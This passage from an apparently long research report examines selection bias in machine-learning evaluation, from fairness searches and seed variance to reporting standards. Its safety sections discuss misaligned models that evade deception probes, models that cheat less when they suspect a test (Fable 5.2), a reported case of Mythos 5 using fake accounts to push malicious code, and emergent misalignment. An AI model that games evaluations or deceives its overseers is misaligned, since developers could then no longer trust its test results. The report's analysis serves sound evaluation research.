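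Arbitrariness can also be a form of discrimination if one group suffers more of it. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* that Canadian law on employment discrimination could already cover this, though this is their interpretation and not a court's. Applicants whose results vary from model to model cannot learn which jobs are worth applying for or what to improve. If these applicants mostly belong to a protected group, that disadvantage could count as an adverse impact, even if the group's overall hiring rate is no lower.

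### The search for a less discriminatory model

Having many equally good models to choose from can also help the people they judge, because some models treat groups more equally than others. In the United States, this matters under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a neutral-looking practice unlawful because of its effects. The plaintiff must first show that the practice disadvantages a protected group. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. Even then, the plaintiff can win by pointing to an alternative that would meet the same need with less disparity.

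*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that the third step puts the burden on the wrong party. A rejected applicant has no access to the lender's data or training program, while the lender's developers already train and compare many models to find an accurate one. They could also compare the models' disparities with little extra effort. Black and colleagues would therefore require the defendant, at the second step, to show that it made a reasonable search. In their view, a company can hardly call a model "necessary" if it could have found an equally accurate and less discriminatory one.

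Black and colleagues point to the online lender Upstart, which agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. By trying every subset of the input data and tuning the hyperparameters, the monitor found alternatives with less disparity and comparable performance. One case cannot show how often such searches succeed. Black and colleagues say that a better alternative almost always exists, but they concede that the improvement may be small, particularly when the original model makes few errors. This is because the limit on discrepancy allows an equally accurate model to change only a few of a very accurate model's decisions.

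*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that several federal and state regulators had by then told companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The federal agencies have since turned away from the disparate-impact doctrine. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Civil rights and community groups sued over that change on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase'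 Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such lawsuit.

Workers can still sue under the disparate-impact test for employment even if an agency decides not to enforce it, because Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In lending, the test has depended more on regulations and agency guidance, so the outcome of the lawsuits matters more there. No federal statute imposes the general duty to search that Black and colleagues propose.

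### Passing a fairness test by luck

Searching for a fairer model also means picking the best run, so it has the same bias. Suppose a lender trains 20 equally accurate models, all of which would approve one group 8 percentage points less often than another. If the measured gap varies between models by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, only because of which applicants are in the test set, the smallest measured gap will average about 5.2 points. The lender could report in good faith that it had found a less discriminatory model, but new applicants would still face a gap of 8 points.

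Ganesh and colleagues use the term "hacking metrics" for the deliberate version, in which a developer searches for a model that meets a regulator's criterion without being fairer in any wider sense. They add that this can also happen by accident, when a search overfits to one fairness measure. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, because in both cases the developer can present a single model with a good score.

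But part of the improvement may be real. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds barely changed. The models therefore did differ in how unequally they served speakers with different accents, so choosing among them could help. Most of that difference reflected overall accuracy, but the gaps between ethnic groups varied from seed to seed largely independently of accuracy.

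Measuring fairness again on new applicants shows how much of a model's apparent advantage is real and how much is luck, as it does for accuracy. Even then, fairness may not be enough to choose one model. When Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS model with the smallest difference in accuracy between African Americans and others, they found 102 models whose difference was within one percentage point of the smallest.

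## Can unsafe models be screened out by testing and retraining?

A developer who can afford several training runs can test each model for safety, discard it if it fails and train another. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that this is far more promising than training a model to pass the same test. He assumed that most runs don't produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend.

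### Retraining until a model passes

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of runs based on them succeed. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it, and repeats this until a model passes. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 would give aligned models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 would give misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is aligned, given that it passed, is

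*(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5*

Screening has raised the chance from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of runs pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, runs on average.

Further tests are easier to handle with odds:

*odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)*

Passing the first test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality multiplies them by nine again, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. Only 9% of runs pass both tests, so the developer now needs about 11 runs on average to get one that does.

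Independence means that a misaligned model that slips past the first test is no more likely than any other misaligned model to slip past the second. This condition is hard to meet. Many researchers look for deception with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites probes that detected deception almost perfectly (AUC of 0.96 to 0.999), but notes that these results all assume the model is lying. A misaligned model whose answers involve no lie could get past all of them. If the misaligned models that passed the first test pass the second as easily as aligned ones do, the chance stays at 50%.

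MacDermott also gives a pessimistic case in which 1% of runs are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test. Passing one test then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. A model that passed seven independent tests of this quality would have a 56% chance of being aligned. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time and misaligned ones 45%, fewer than 1% of runs pass all seven, so the developer needs about 118 runs on average to get one that does.

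### Training a model to pass

The alternative is to add a penalty during training whenever the model fails the test. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it will probably reach that nearby model before it reaches an aligned one. If every model then passes, passing is no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment is still 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a guess about how training would go.

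Teke (2026) gives a small example of the problem in *ufakzeka-1*, which describes building a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. One test checks whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological and incendiary weapons. At one stage the safety training data followed the same template as the test questions, and the model refused all 64 requests. When Teke reworded them, it refused 34. Teke then wrote training examples with many more phrasings and kept the test's own phrasings out of the data. The released model refused all 64 requests in wording it had not seen.

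Training for the tested behaviour therefore worked once the test was separate from the training data. Other results are also mixed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that earlier studies found training against a probe can either teach a model to evade it or really improve behaviour, depending on the quality of the probe, the training algorithm and how tightly changes to the model were limited during training. The paper's method refits the probes as the model changes to keep them up to date.

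Some critics of MacDermott's argument accept the arithmetic but think it draws too sharp a line between training and testing. Ordinary training already rewards some of what safety tests measure, and text from the internet may describe the tests themselves. No test is wholly separate from training, so developers should decide deliberately which signals to train on and which to hold back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which cites MacDermott, argues that training on imperfect signals of good behaviour can help to produce it. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.)

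We can use the odds formula to see when training on a signal helps. Suppose training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass the test from 10% to 30%. The test now multiplies the odds of alignment by three instead of nine, but the odds start at 2:3, so they end at 2:1. A model that passes then has a 67% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from screening alone. If training raises the share of aligned models only to 20% and every model passes, the chance falls to 20%.

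A developer who can afford only one training run cannot discard the model and try again, so the test can serve only as a warning, and the developer has more reason to use a good signal in training. A signal may also be more useful early in training, before the model is capable enough to fake the right answer.

### When all the runs share one fate

The 50% figure assumes that each run has an independent 10% chance of success. In practice, the ideas all come from one research community, and often from one team, and the runs may use nearly the same data and architecture. If one idea fails for a deep reason, the others may fail for the same reason.

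Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of runs are aligned or that none are. The average is still 10%. In the favourable case, the share of runs that pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and a model that passes is aligned with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. In the unfavourable case, one misaligned model in ten still passes, so a developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a model that passes and is misaligned. The overall chance is

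*0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.35*

More failures before the first pass now make it less likely that the passing model is aligned, because failures are more common in the unfavourable case. The chance that it is aligned is still 50% if the first model passes, but it falls to 38% if the fifth is the first to pass and 21% if the tenth is. An outsider who learns only that the released model passed cannot know which of these probabilities applies.

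A second independent test helps much less here if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. It raises the chance that the released model is aligned to 95% in the favourable case but leaves it at zero in the other, so the average is only 48%. Setting a limit in advance works better. In the unfavourable case only one run in 100 passes both tests, so a developer who stops after 20 runs will usually have nothing to release, which is the right result. Across both cases, a model that passes both tests within 20 runs has an 80% chance of being aligned. However, there is a 42% chance that no model passes, which a company that has paid for 20 runs will find hard to accept.

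### Developers who learn from failures

Developers rarely choose what to try next at random. They read the failed model's answers, work out what went wrong and change the training recipe. This approach falls between pure retraining and training on the test. The test doesn't directly change the weights, but information about it still reaches the next model through the developer's decisions, as it does when developers reuse a validation set.

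A change to training can remove the cause of a failure or only the symptom. If a model fails because it lies about its mistakes, the developer might find and fix the part of training that rewarded lying, or might add examples of honest answers to questions much like those in the test. Either change could raise the test score by the same amount. Suppose that after several rounds of changes, misaligned models pass 50% of the time instead of 10%. If the changes haven't increased the share of models that are aligned, a model that passes has only a 17% chance of being aligned. For that chance to return to 50%, the changes would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to about 36%.

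Failed runs are useful evidence of which ideas are poor, and developers may well use them to improve the training recipe. To keep an independent check as well, a developer can reserve some tests for the final decision, as the Tülu team did with its unseen benchmarks, and tell the people who design the recipe only whether a model passed them.

### How much safety varies between fine-tuning runs

Screening helps only if some runs are safer than others. The 150-model study found that the pretraining run had a strong effect on which jailbreaks work. Few developers can repeat pretraining, but fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat.

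In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured how many it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, after four passes through the data.

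This is weaker evidence than it looks. The models' answers were sampled at random, so the gap reflects sampling luck as well as the seed. If the five models were equally harmful, each score would have a standard error of up to 2 points. Fraser and colleagues also picked the largest gap from 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and with 2-point errors the largest gap would typically be about 8 points by chance alone. The true error is probably smaller, because requests that every model fulfils or refuses add no noise, but the models' real harmfulness may still have differed by much less than 9 points.

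Fine-tuning also made the models substantially more harmful for every combination of model and dataset. Choosing the best of five seeds would not have restored the original safety, since a model that fulfils 73% of unsafe requests would fail any reasonable test. When Fraser and colleagues instead fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than when fine-tuned on the human-written answers, a bigger improvement than changing the seed could have produced.

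Teke's Turkish model gives clearer evidence that seeds matter, though for a behaviour unrelated to safety. In one check, the user gives their name, a long story follows, and the model must then recall the name without confusing it with a character's. Three models trained with the released recipe from different seeds failed this check 3, 9 and 18 times in 50. If the three were equally good at it, results this far apart would occur less than one time in a thousand.

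Picking the best seed also biases the result of such a check. The released model gave evasive answers 4.2% of the time, the same rate as the best of the three models on that measure. If both sets of figures list the models in the same order, it also failed the check 3 times, or 6%. On a later version of the check with 200 trials, it failed 38 times, or 19%. The new trials may have been harder, but we would also expect a rise like this if the first figure was low partly by luck.

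### Choosing an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also screen the checkpoints of a single run, which requires no extra training. This could help with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. Two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did with only one.

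The contrast between seeds depends partly on where the significance threshold falls. On the 10-point alignment scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. Training with the first seed may also have made the model somewhat less aligned.

Seven combinations of model and seed became significantly misaligned by the end of training. For each one, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that was not yet significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven, this checkpoint had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. For one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, this checkpoint came after 8 of 40 training steps and had learned 93% of the task.

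These checkpoints passed one particular test, which found no significant difference but may have missed a small one. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring out bad behaviour. The early DeepSeek checkpoint became worse by about as much as the model trained on secure code, but the early checkpoint of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model. A developer who had used only the ordinary prompts would have accepted both. A developer who tested truthfulness separately would also have rejected different models, because only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both general misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

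Early stopping failed when the task was closer to the behaviour being tested. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained to give reckless medical advice became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint with 90% of the skill. Other experiments suggest changing how a model trains may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), runs with different learning schedules all produced misalignment, and the apparent differences between them shrank as the researchers tested more answers. This resembles the unfavourable case in the calculation above, where retraining mostly gives an unsafe model more chances to pass.

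Results in this area can also depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. A checkpoint that looks safe could have scored well for an equally superficial reason.

### Models that suspect a test

The most serious limit on screening is that a model may behave better because it suspects a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

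Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Claude models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

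A change like Fable 5.2's could let an unsafe model pass a strict screen. Suppose a developer rejects any model that cheats in any of ten independent attempts. A model that cheats 34% of the time passes about 1.6% of the time. If it recognises the test and cheats only 7% of the time, it passes 48% of the time, even though it behaves the same in ordinary use. Retraining makes this worse, because the misaligned models that pass the screen will mostly be those that recognise it. A second test that they also recognise would do little to raise the 50%.

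Models can also do worse in tests than in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six succeeded less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that the task was a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The main effect of this fault is to make a screen reject more good models. If aligned models passed only 60% of the time in MacDermott's example, a model that passed would have a 40% chance of being aligned, and the developer would need 6.7 runs instead of 5.6.

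Developers therefore need to know the direction and size of test awareness's effect on each model's results, but published results often leave this out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's automated audit linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But by cheema's account, the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

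Even experts with access to the models can disagree about the cause of a good result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI had both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. If test awareness was the cause, a developer who chose a newer model for its test results may have chosen the one better at recognising tests.

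One response is to collect evidence that doesn't come from an obvious test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which people or models look for failures. Monitoring real use avoids an artificial setting, but developers can use it to reject a model only after people have started to rely on that model.

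## What must be reported for a score to be interpretable?

The details a developer must publish with a score depend on whether it describes a training recipe or one chosen model. For a recipe, readers need the average over several runs, the spread between them, the seeds and the number of runs that failed. For a chosen model, they need a score on data that wasn't used to choose it, the number of candidates and the selection rule.

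Failed runs count towards a recipe's result because anyone who repeats the recipe may get one. If eight runs out of ten score about 70 and the other two collapse and score 20, the recipe's average is 60. A developer may reasonably discard the collapsed runs, but discarding them then becomes part of the recipe, and each usable model takes 1.25 runs on average. A report that eight of ten runs succeeded, and that those eight averaged 70, gives readers both the success rate and the average score of a usable model.

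Developers also have to say which settings are part of the recipe. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) retrained a fine-tuning method that a public ranking had listed as the best for summarising news articles. The original paper had reported the best of ten seeds. When Hagmann and colleagues compared the best new model with the best baseline, the new method won by 0.3 points (44.41 against 44.09). When they counted all 30 combinations of its permitted settings and five seeds, it lost by 1.9 points (42.21 against 44.15). The seed explained less than 1% of the variation in scores and the method's main setting explained 15%, so error bars over seeds would not have shown the problem. The second comparison is harsh, since a developer who has found a good value for that setting won't use the others. But someone who can't search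 for a good value would probably do better with the baseline.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer trains two recipes *n* times each. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the scores between runs of one recipe, from all causes, and *δ* the true difference the developer hopes to detect. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ√(2/n)*. It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in all. Setting *δ* equal to 2.80 *σ√(2/n)* and solving for *n* gives

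*n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²*

Detecting a difference equal to the standard deviation between runs therefore takes 16 runs of each recipe, and detecting half that difference takes 64. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, where the standard deviation between seeds was 1.33 points, detecting a one-point improvement would take about 28 runs of each recipe. The same rule gives about 30 for the Greek fine-tuning experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's figure of 40 is consistent with a 90% chance of detection, which raises the 16 in the rule to 21.

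Many papers use three runs. By the same rule, three runs of each recipe can detect only differences of about 2.3*σ* or more, which is 3.1 points for the large Tülu model. This is optimistic, because the rule assumes that the developer already knows *σ*. Three runs per recipe give only a rough estimate of it, so the usual t-test requires a difference of 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, and the detectable difference rises to about 3.1*σ*. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) adds that the error rates of such tests become inaccurate when the scores violate the tests' assumptions. Occasional collapses violate those assumptions, and a small experiment may not include any. If one run in ten collapses, three runs will include no collapse 73% of the time.

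A developer can estimate *σ* from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using about ten seeds and deciding on the smallest improvement worth detecting. With ten runs, the true *σ* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, so the comparison could need half as many runs as calculated or more than three times as many.

The runs must also be independent. The MultiBERTs collection has 25 pretraining runs, and fine-tuning each five times produces 125 models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses only one fine-tuned model from each pretraining run, because models that share a pretraining run tend to resemble each other. Counting all 125 as independent runs would make the average look more precise than it is.

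Too few runs can also make two different recipes look the same. With three runs each, a t-test misses a true difference of 2*σ* more than half the time, so "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two recipes are equal. An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the developer fixed beforehand.

### The expected best score for a given budget

A developer who tunes hyperparameters usually publishes only the best result of the search. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) proposes also publishing the expected best validation score for every budget up to the number of trials run, so that readers can see what a smaller search would probably have found. The calculation reuses the scores from the search and needs no further training.

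Suppose five random trials scored 70, 72, 73, 75 and 80. A single trial would score 74 on average. For a budget of two trials, there are ten possible pairs. The better score is 80 in four of them, 75 in three, 73 in two and 72 in one, so the expected best score is

*(4 × 80 + 3 × 75 + 2 × 73 + 1 × 72) / 10 = 76.3*

Someone who reads only "80" may expect to match it after two trials, and will probably be disappointed.

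The original formula gives 75.8 for this example because it allows a pair to contain the same trial twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average, and proposed counting pairs without repetition, as above. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, this bias reversed the ranking of two text classifiers at budgets of 20 or more.

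Dodge and colleagues show that the tuning budget can change which model scores higher. They tuned two classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression and a neural network, with 50 random trials each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets below about ten trials, and the neural network did better after that. Measuring the budget in trials still favours the network, because its trials took much longer. One trial took 39 seconds for the network and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression, which ran on a less specialised processor, so all 50 logistic regression trials took about as long as two network trials.

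The same method can reveal unequal tuning in published work. Dodge and colleagues retuned four models from a paper on textual reasoning to find how many trials each would need to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed two, and the model the paper proposed needed 20. With a large budget, all four did substantially better than the paper had reported.

These curves assume random search, so they do not apply when a developer adjusts settings by hand after each result. They also depend on the ranges searched, and changing the ranges can change which model scores best. Finally, they show validation scores, so they still include the bias from selecting the best run.

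The curve is also only an estimate. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using two different samples of 25 trials, and one classifier overtook the other in only one of the samples. The paper therefore draws a band that contains the whole curve with a stated probability. If one trial scores at most *y* with probability *F(y)*, then the best of *k* trials scores at most *y* with probability *F(y)*<sup>k</sup>, so limits on *F* give limits on the curve at every budget. With 48 trials of each model, such bands were enough to show that a newer version of the language model DeBERTa beat the older one at all budgets.

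### A score for one chosen model

A score on fresh data needs no correction for selection, whether the developer chose from three candidates or three hundred. Readers still need the number of candidates to know how much searching the result took. Dodge and colleagues praise a 2018 extension of BERT because its developers reported taking the best of 20 or 100 random starts and published the distribution of validation results.

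If the only available score is the one used to choose the model, readers cannot judge it without knowing how many candidates were compared. This is why Singh and colleagues objected to the publication of one rating after 27 variants were tested privately. When all the candidates are public, statisticians can estimate the selection bias and subtract it. Xu and colleagues did this in split-half tests and cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Their method uses the models on the leaderboard, so it cannot correct for variants that a company tested and withdrew.

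### A set of plausible winners

When several candidates have similar scores, a developer can report all those that might be the best. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) traces this method, called multiple comparisons with the best, to work by Hsu and Edwards in the early 1980s.

Suppose ten models take the same test. The top three score 80, 79 and 77.5, and the rest score 76 or less. The difference between any two has a standard error of 1.2 points. The developer drops every model that scores more than a certain margin below the leader, and sets the margin so that the truly best model has at most a 5% chance of being dropped. That model is dropped only if at least one of its nine competitors beats it by more than the margin, so it is enough to limit each competitor's chance of doing so to 0.56% (5% divided by nine). This requires a margin of 2.54 standard errors, or about 3 points. The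 developer therefore keeps the top three models and drops the other seven.

Hsu's version gives each model an interval for its score minus the best score among the others. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains that a model is ruled out if the upper end of its interval is zero and identified as the best if the lower end is zero. Any other model could still be the best.

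A model's inclusion in the set means only that the data do not rule it out. But developers can then choose among these models by cost or safety and report that they did, without implying that accuracy decided the choice.

The size of the set depends on how close the models are and how precisely the test separates them. The set held 8 to 35 models for the tasks in *The Leaderboard Lottery*, while *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) narrowed a set of Chatbot Arena models down to one. The size also depends on the statistical method. In a student competition with 44 entries, analysed in *Locally minimax optimal confidence sets for the best model* (2025), dividing the error rate equally among competitors, as in the example above, left 41 possible winners, while the paper's own method left about 17.

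Precision also improves when the calculation accounts for all models having answered the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for six language models on 1,497 questions, grouped by subject. If the candidates are recipes, however, the margin of error must come from the spread between runs, no matter how many questions are used.

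### Seed spread in medical imaging

Medical imaging papers often claim that a new method beats an old one after a single run of each. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated in 2025 that in 86% of papers on classification, and 53% of those on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour), the claim had more than a 5% chance of being false. They counted only luck with the test cases. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the luck of the seed. For segmentation, the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

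*(s*<sub>A</sub>*² + s*<sub>B</sub>*² − 2r s*<sub>A</sub>*s*<sub>B</sub>*) / n + τ*<sub>A</sub>*² + τ*<sub>B</sub>*²*

Here *s* is the spread of a method's scores between patients, *r* the correlation between the two methods' scores, *n* the number of test cases and *τ* the spread between seeds. Adding test cases shrinks the first part of the formula but not the seed part. Sanchez and colleagues set *τ* to 1 point, a middling value among those from earlier studies, which ranged from 0.2 to 2.4. With their values, the formula gives the lead a new method needs to reduce the risk of a false claim to 5%.

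| Test cases | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed with a seed spread of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

In the simulation, the requirements were even stricter for classification. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead carried more than a 5% risk.

The thresholds for large tests are probably too high. The seed spreads came from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where much of the variation between runs may be luck with those cases, as it was for Jordan's image networks. The first part of the formula already covers some of that luck. Sanchez and colleagues also expect a smaller spread on larger tests, and they warn against basing decisions on their simulation.

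The seed part applies because the papers' claims are about methods. A hospital choosing between two finished models can leave it out. Researchers comparing methods can reduce it by training more runs. With five runs of each method, the 2.3 points in the last row fall to 1.0.

### Testing the median run

In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) report results for their method separately from results for a single model. They trained a short text which, when added to a prompt, helps a language model avoid misleading passages when it answers questions. Three training runs scored 53.43, 52.83 and 53.90, against 51.48 without the text. For the method, they report the average of 53.39 and the standard deviation of 0.54. Their question-by-question significance tests need a single model, so they used the run that scored 53.43, which they point out is the median of the three and not the best. They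 also used the final checkpoint of every run, so there was no second selection within each run.

The paper lists the individual runs, so readers can check its summaries. The three-run average beats 14 competing methods on all five datasets, but Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that one of the runs loses to a competitor on one dataset. They also repeated the first run with the same seed and got a score of 53.33.

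They are less careful about noise, describing the gain as more than ten times the largest underlying source of variation. The average gain of 1.91 points is 19 times the difference between the two runs with the same seed, but only about 3.5 times the spread between seeds. With three runs, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 3.2 points. The seeds changed only how the training questions were grouped and ordered, so the full spread could be larger.

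### Plans, checklists and run logs

Readers can't check how a developer chose a model unless the developer recorded the process. In preregistration, researchers write down their plan and have it time-stamped before they see the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes doing this in two stages. Before training, researchers state the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After validation but before the final test, they record the model, its seeds and hyperparameters, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to the plan.

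The first stage makes it harder to redefine the task until the result looks good. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares, because few posts do. A model that predicts the actual number of shares from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both may publish only the first result.

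The form does less to prevent researchers from picking the best run. Its first stage does not require them to state how many runs they will make or how they will choose among them, and the second stage collects the seeds only after the choice. A developer could fill in the form truthfully and still select the best of 50 seeds. Requiring the number of runs, the definition of a failed run and the selection rule in the first stage would fix this.

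Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students in supervised 90-minute sessions. Five saw some benefit, but several needed reminders to commit to a choice. Three said that after a disappointing test result they would take steps that involved going back to the test data. Participants also worried about the time the form would take, and one noted that a researcher could depart from the plan unnoticed. The trial shows that the form is usable, but not that researchers would follow it unsupervised.

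A checklist takes relatively little work because researchers can fill it in at the end. The REFORMS checklist, for scientific studies that use machine learning, has 32 questions. In *REFORMS checklist template*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues ask for the method of selecting the reported model, the range of hyperparameters with a justification, and uncertainty estimates with an explanation of how they were calculated. They also ask for descriptions of "all models trained", but not explicitly for the number of runs. Researchers may leave an item blank if they explain why. A checklist makes omissions visible, but it can't reveal runs that researchers don't mention.

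The best evidence on compliance comes from before such checklists were common. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against their own list. They found that 92% described how the data was split and 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters. Only 10% gave the number of trials, 10% the distribution of scores and 8% the ranges searched. No paper reported everything on the list. The papers mostly described the chosen model but not the search that produced it, which readers need to know about to judge the model's score.

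A complete run log would fill that gap. It lists every run the developer started, with the time, seed, settings, scores and reason for stopping. Readers can use it to count the candidates and failures and to plot an expected-best curve. Training software can write the log automatically, so the main drawback is that competitors may learn from it. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing the scores and withholding the settings. One of the students suggested time-stamping each step, which makes it harder to rewrite a log afterwards but does not prove that the log includes every run. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of automated research systems had published seeds or execution records, even though such systems can keep these records with almost no effort.

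### Models that developers can train only once

A company that spends months on one pretraining run can't repeat it 16 times, but it can still give an interpretable score for the model it has. People who use a frontier model use that particular set of weights, so they need to know how well those weights perform, which the company can measure on new tasks without a second run. If no new tasks are available, the company can choose the model on half of the existing tasks and publish its score on the other half, though the standard error will be about 1.4 times as large as with the full set.

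A single run cannot support a claim about the recipe, such as the claim that a new architecture is better than the old one. A developer who makes such a claim should at least say that it rests on one run of each.

Repeated runs of a smaller model include every stage of training, but their scores may not vary as much as a larger model's would. Scores for the large Tülu model varied ten times as much across seeds as those for the small one, so an error bar from the small model would have been far too narrow for the large one.

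Developers can also repeat only the late stages, such as fine-tuning, on the full-sized model itself. This misses the variation from pretraining, so it gives a lower limit on the spread in scores. If repeated fine-tuning gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points, fine-tuning alone can make two single runs of the same recipe differ by up to about 1.4 points (0.5 × √2 × 1.96, a 95% range). A lead smaller than this does not show that a new recipe is better, and a larger one may still come from a lucky pretraining run.
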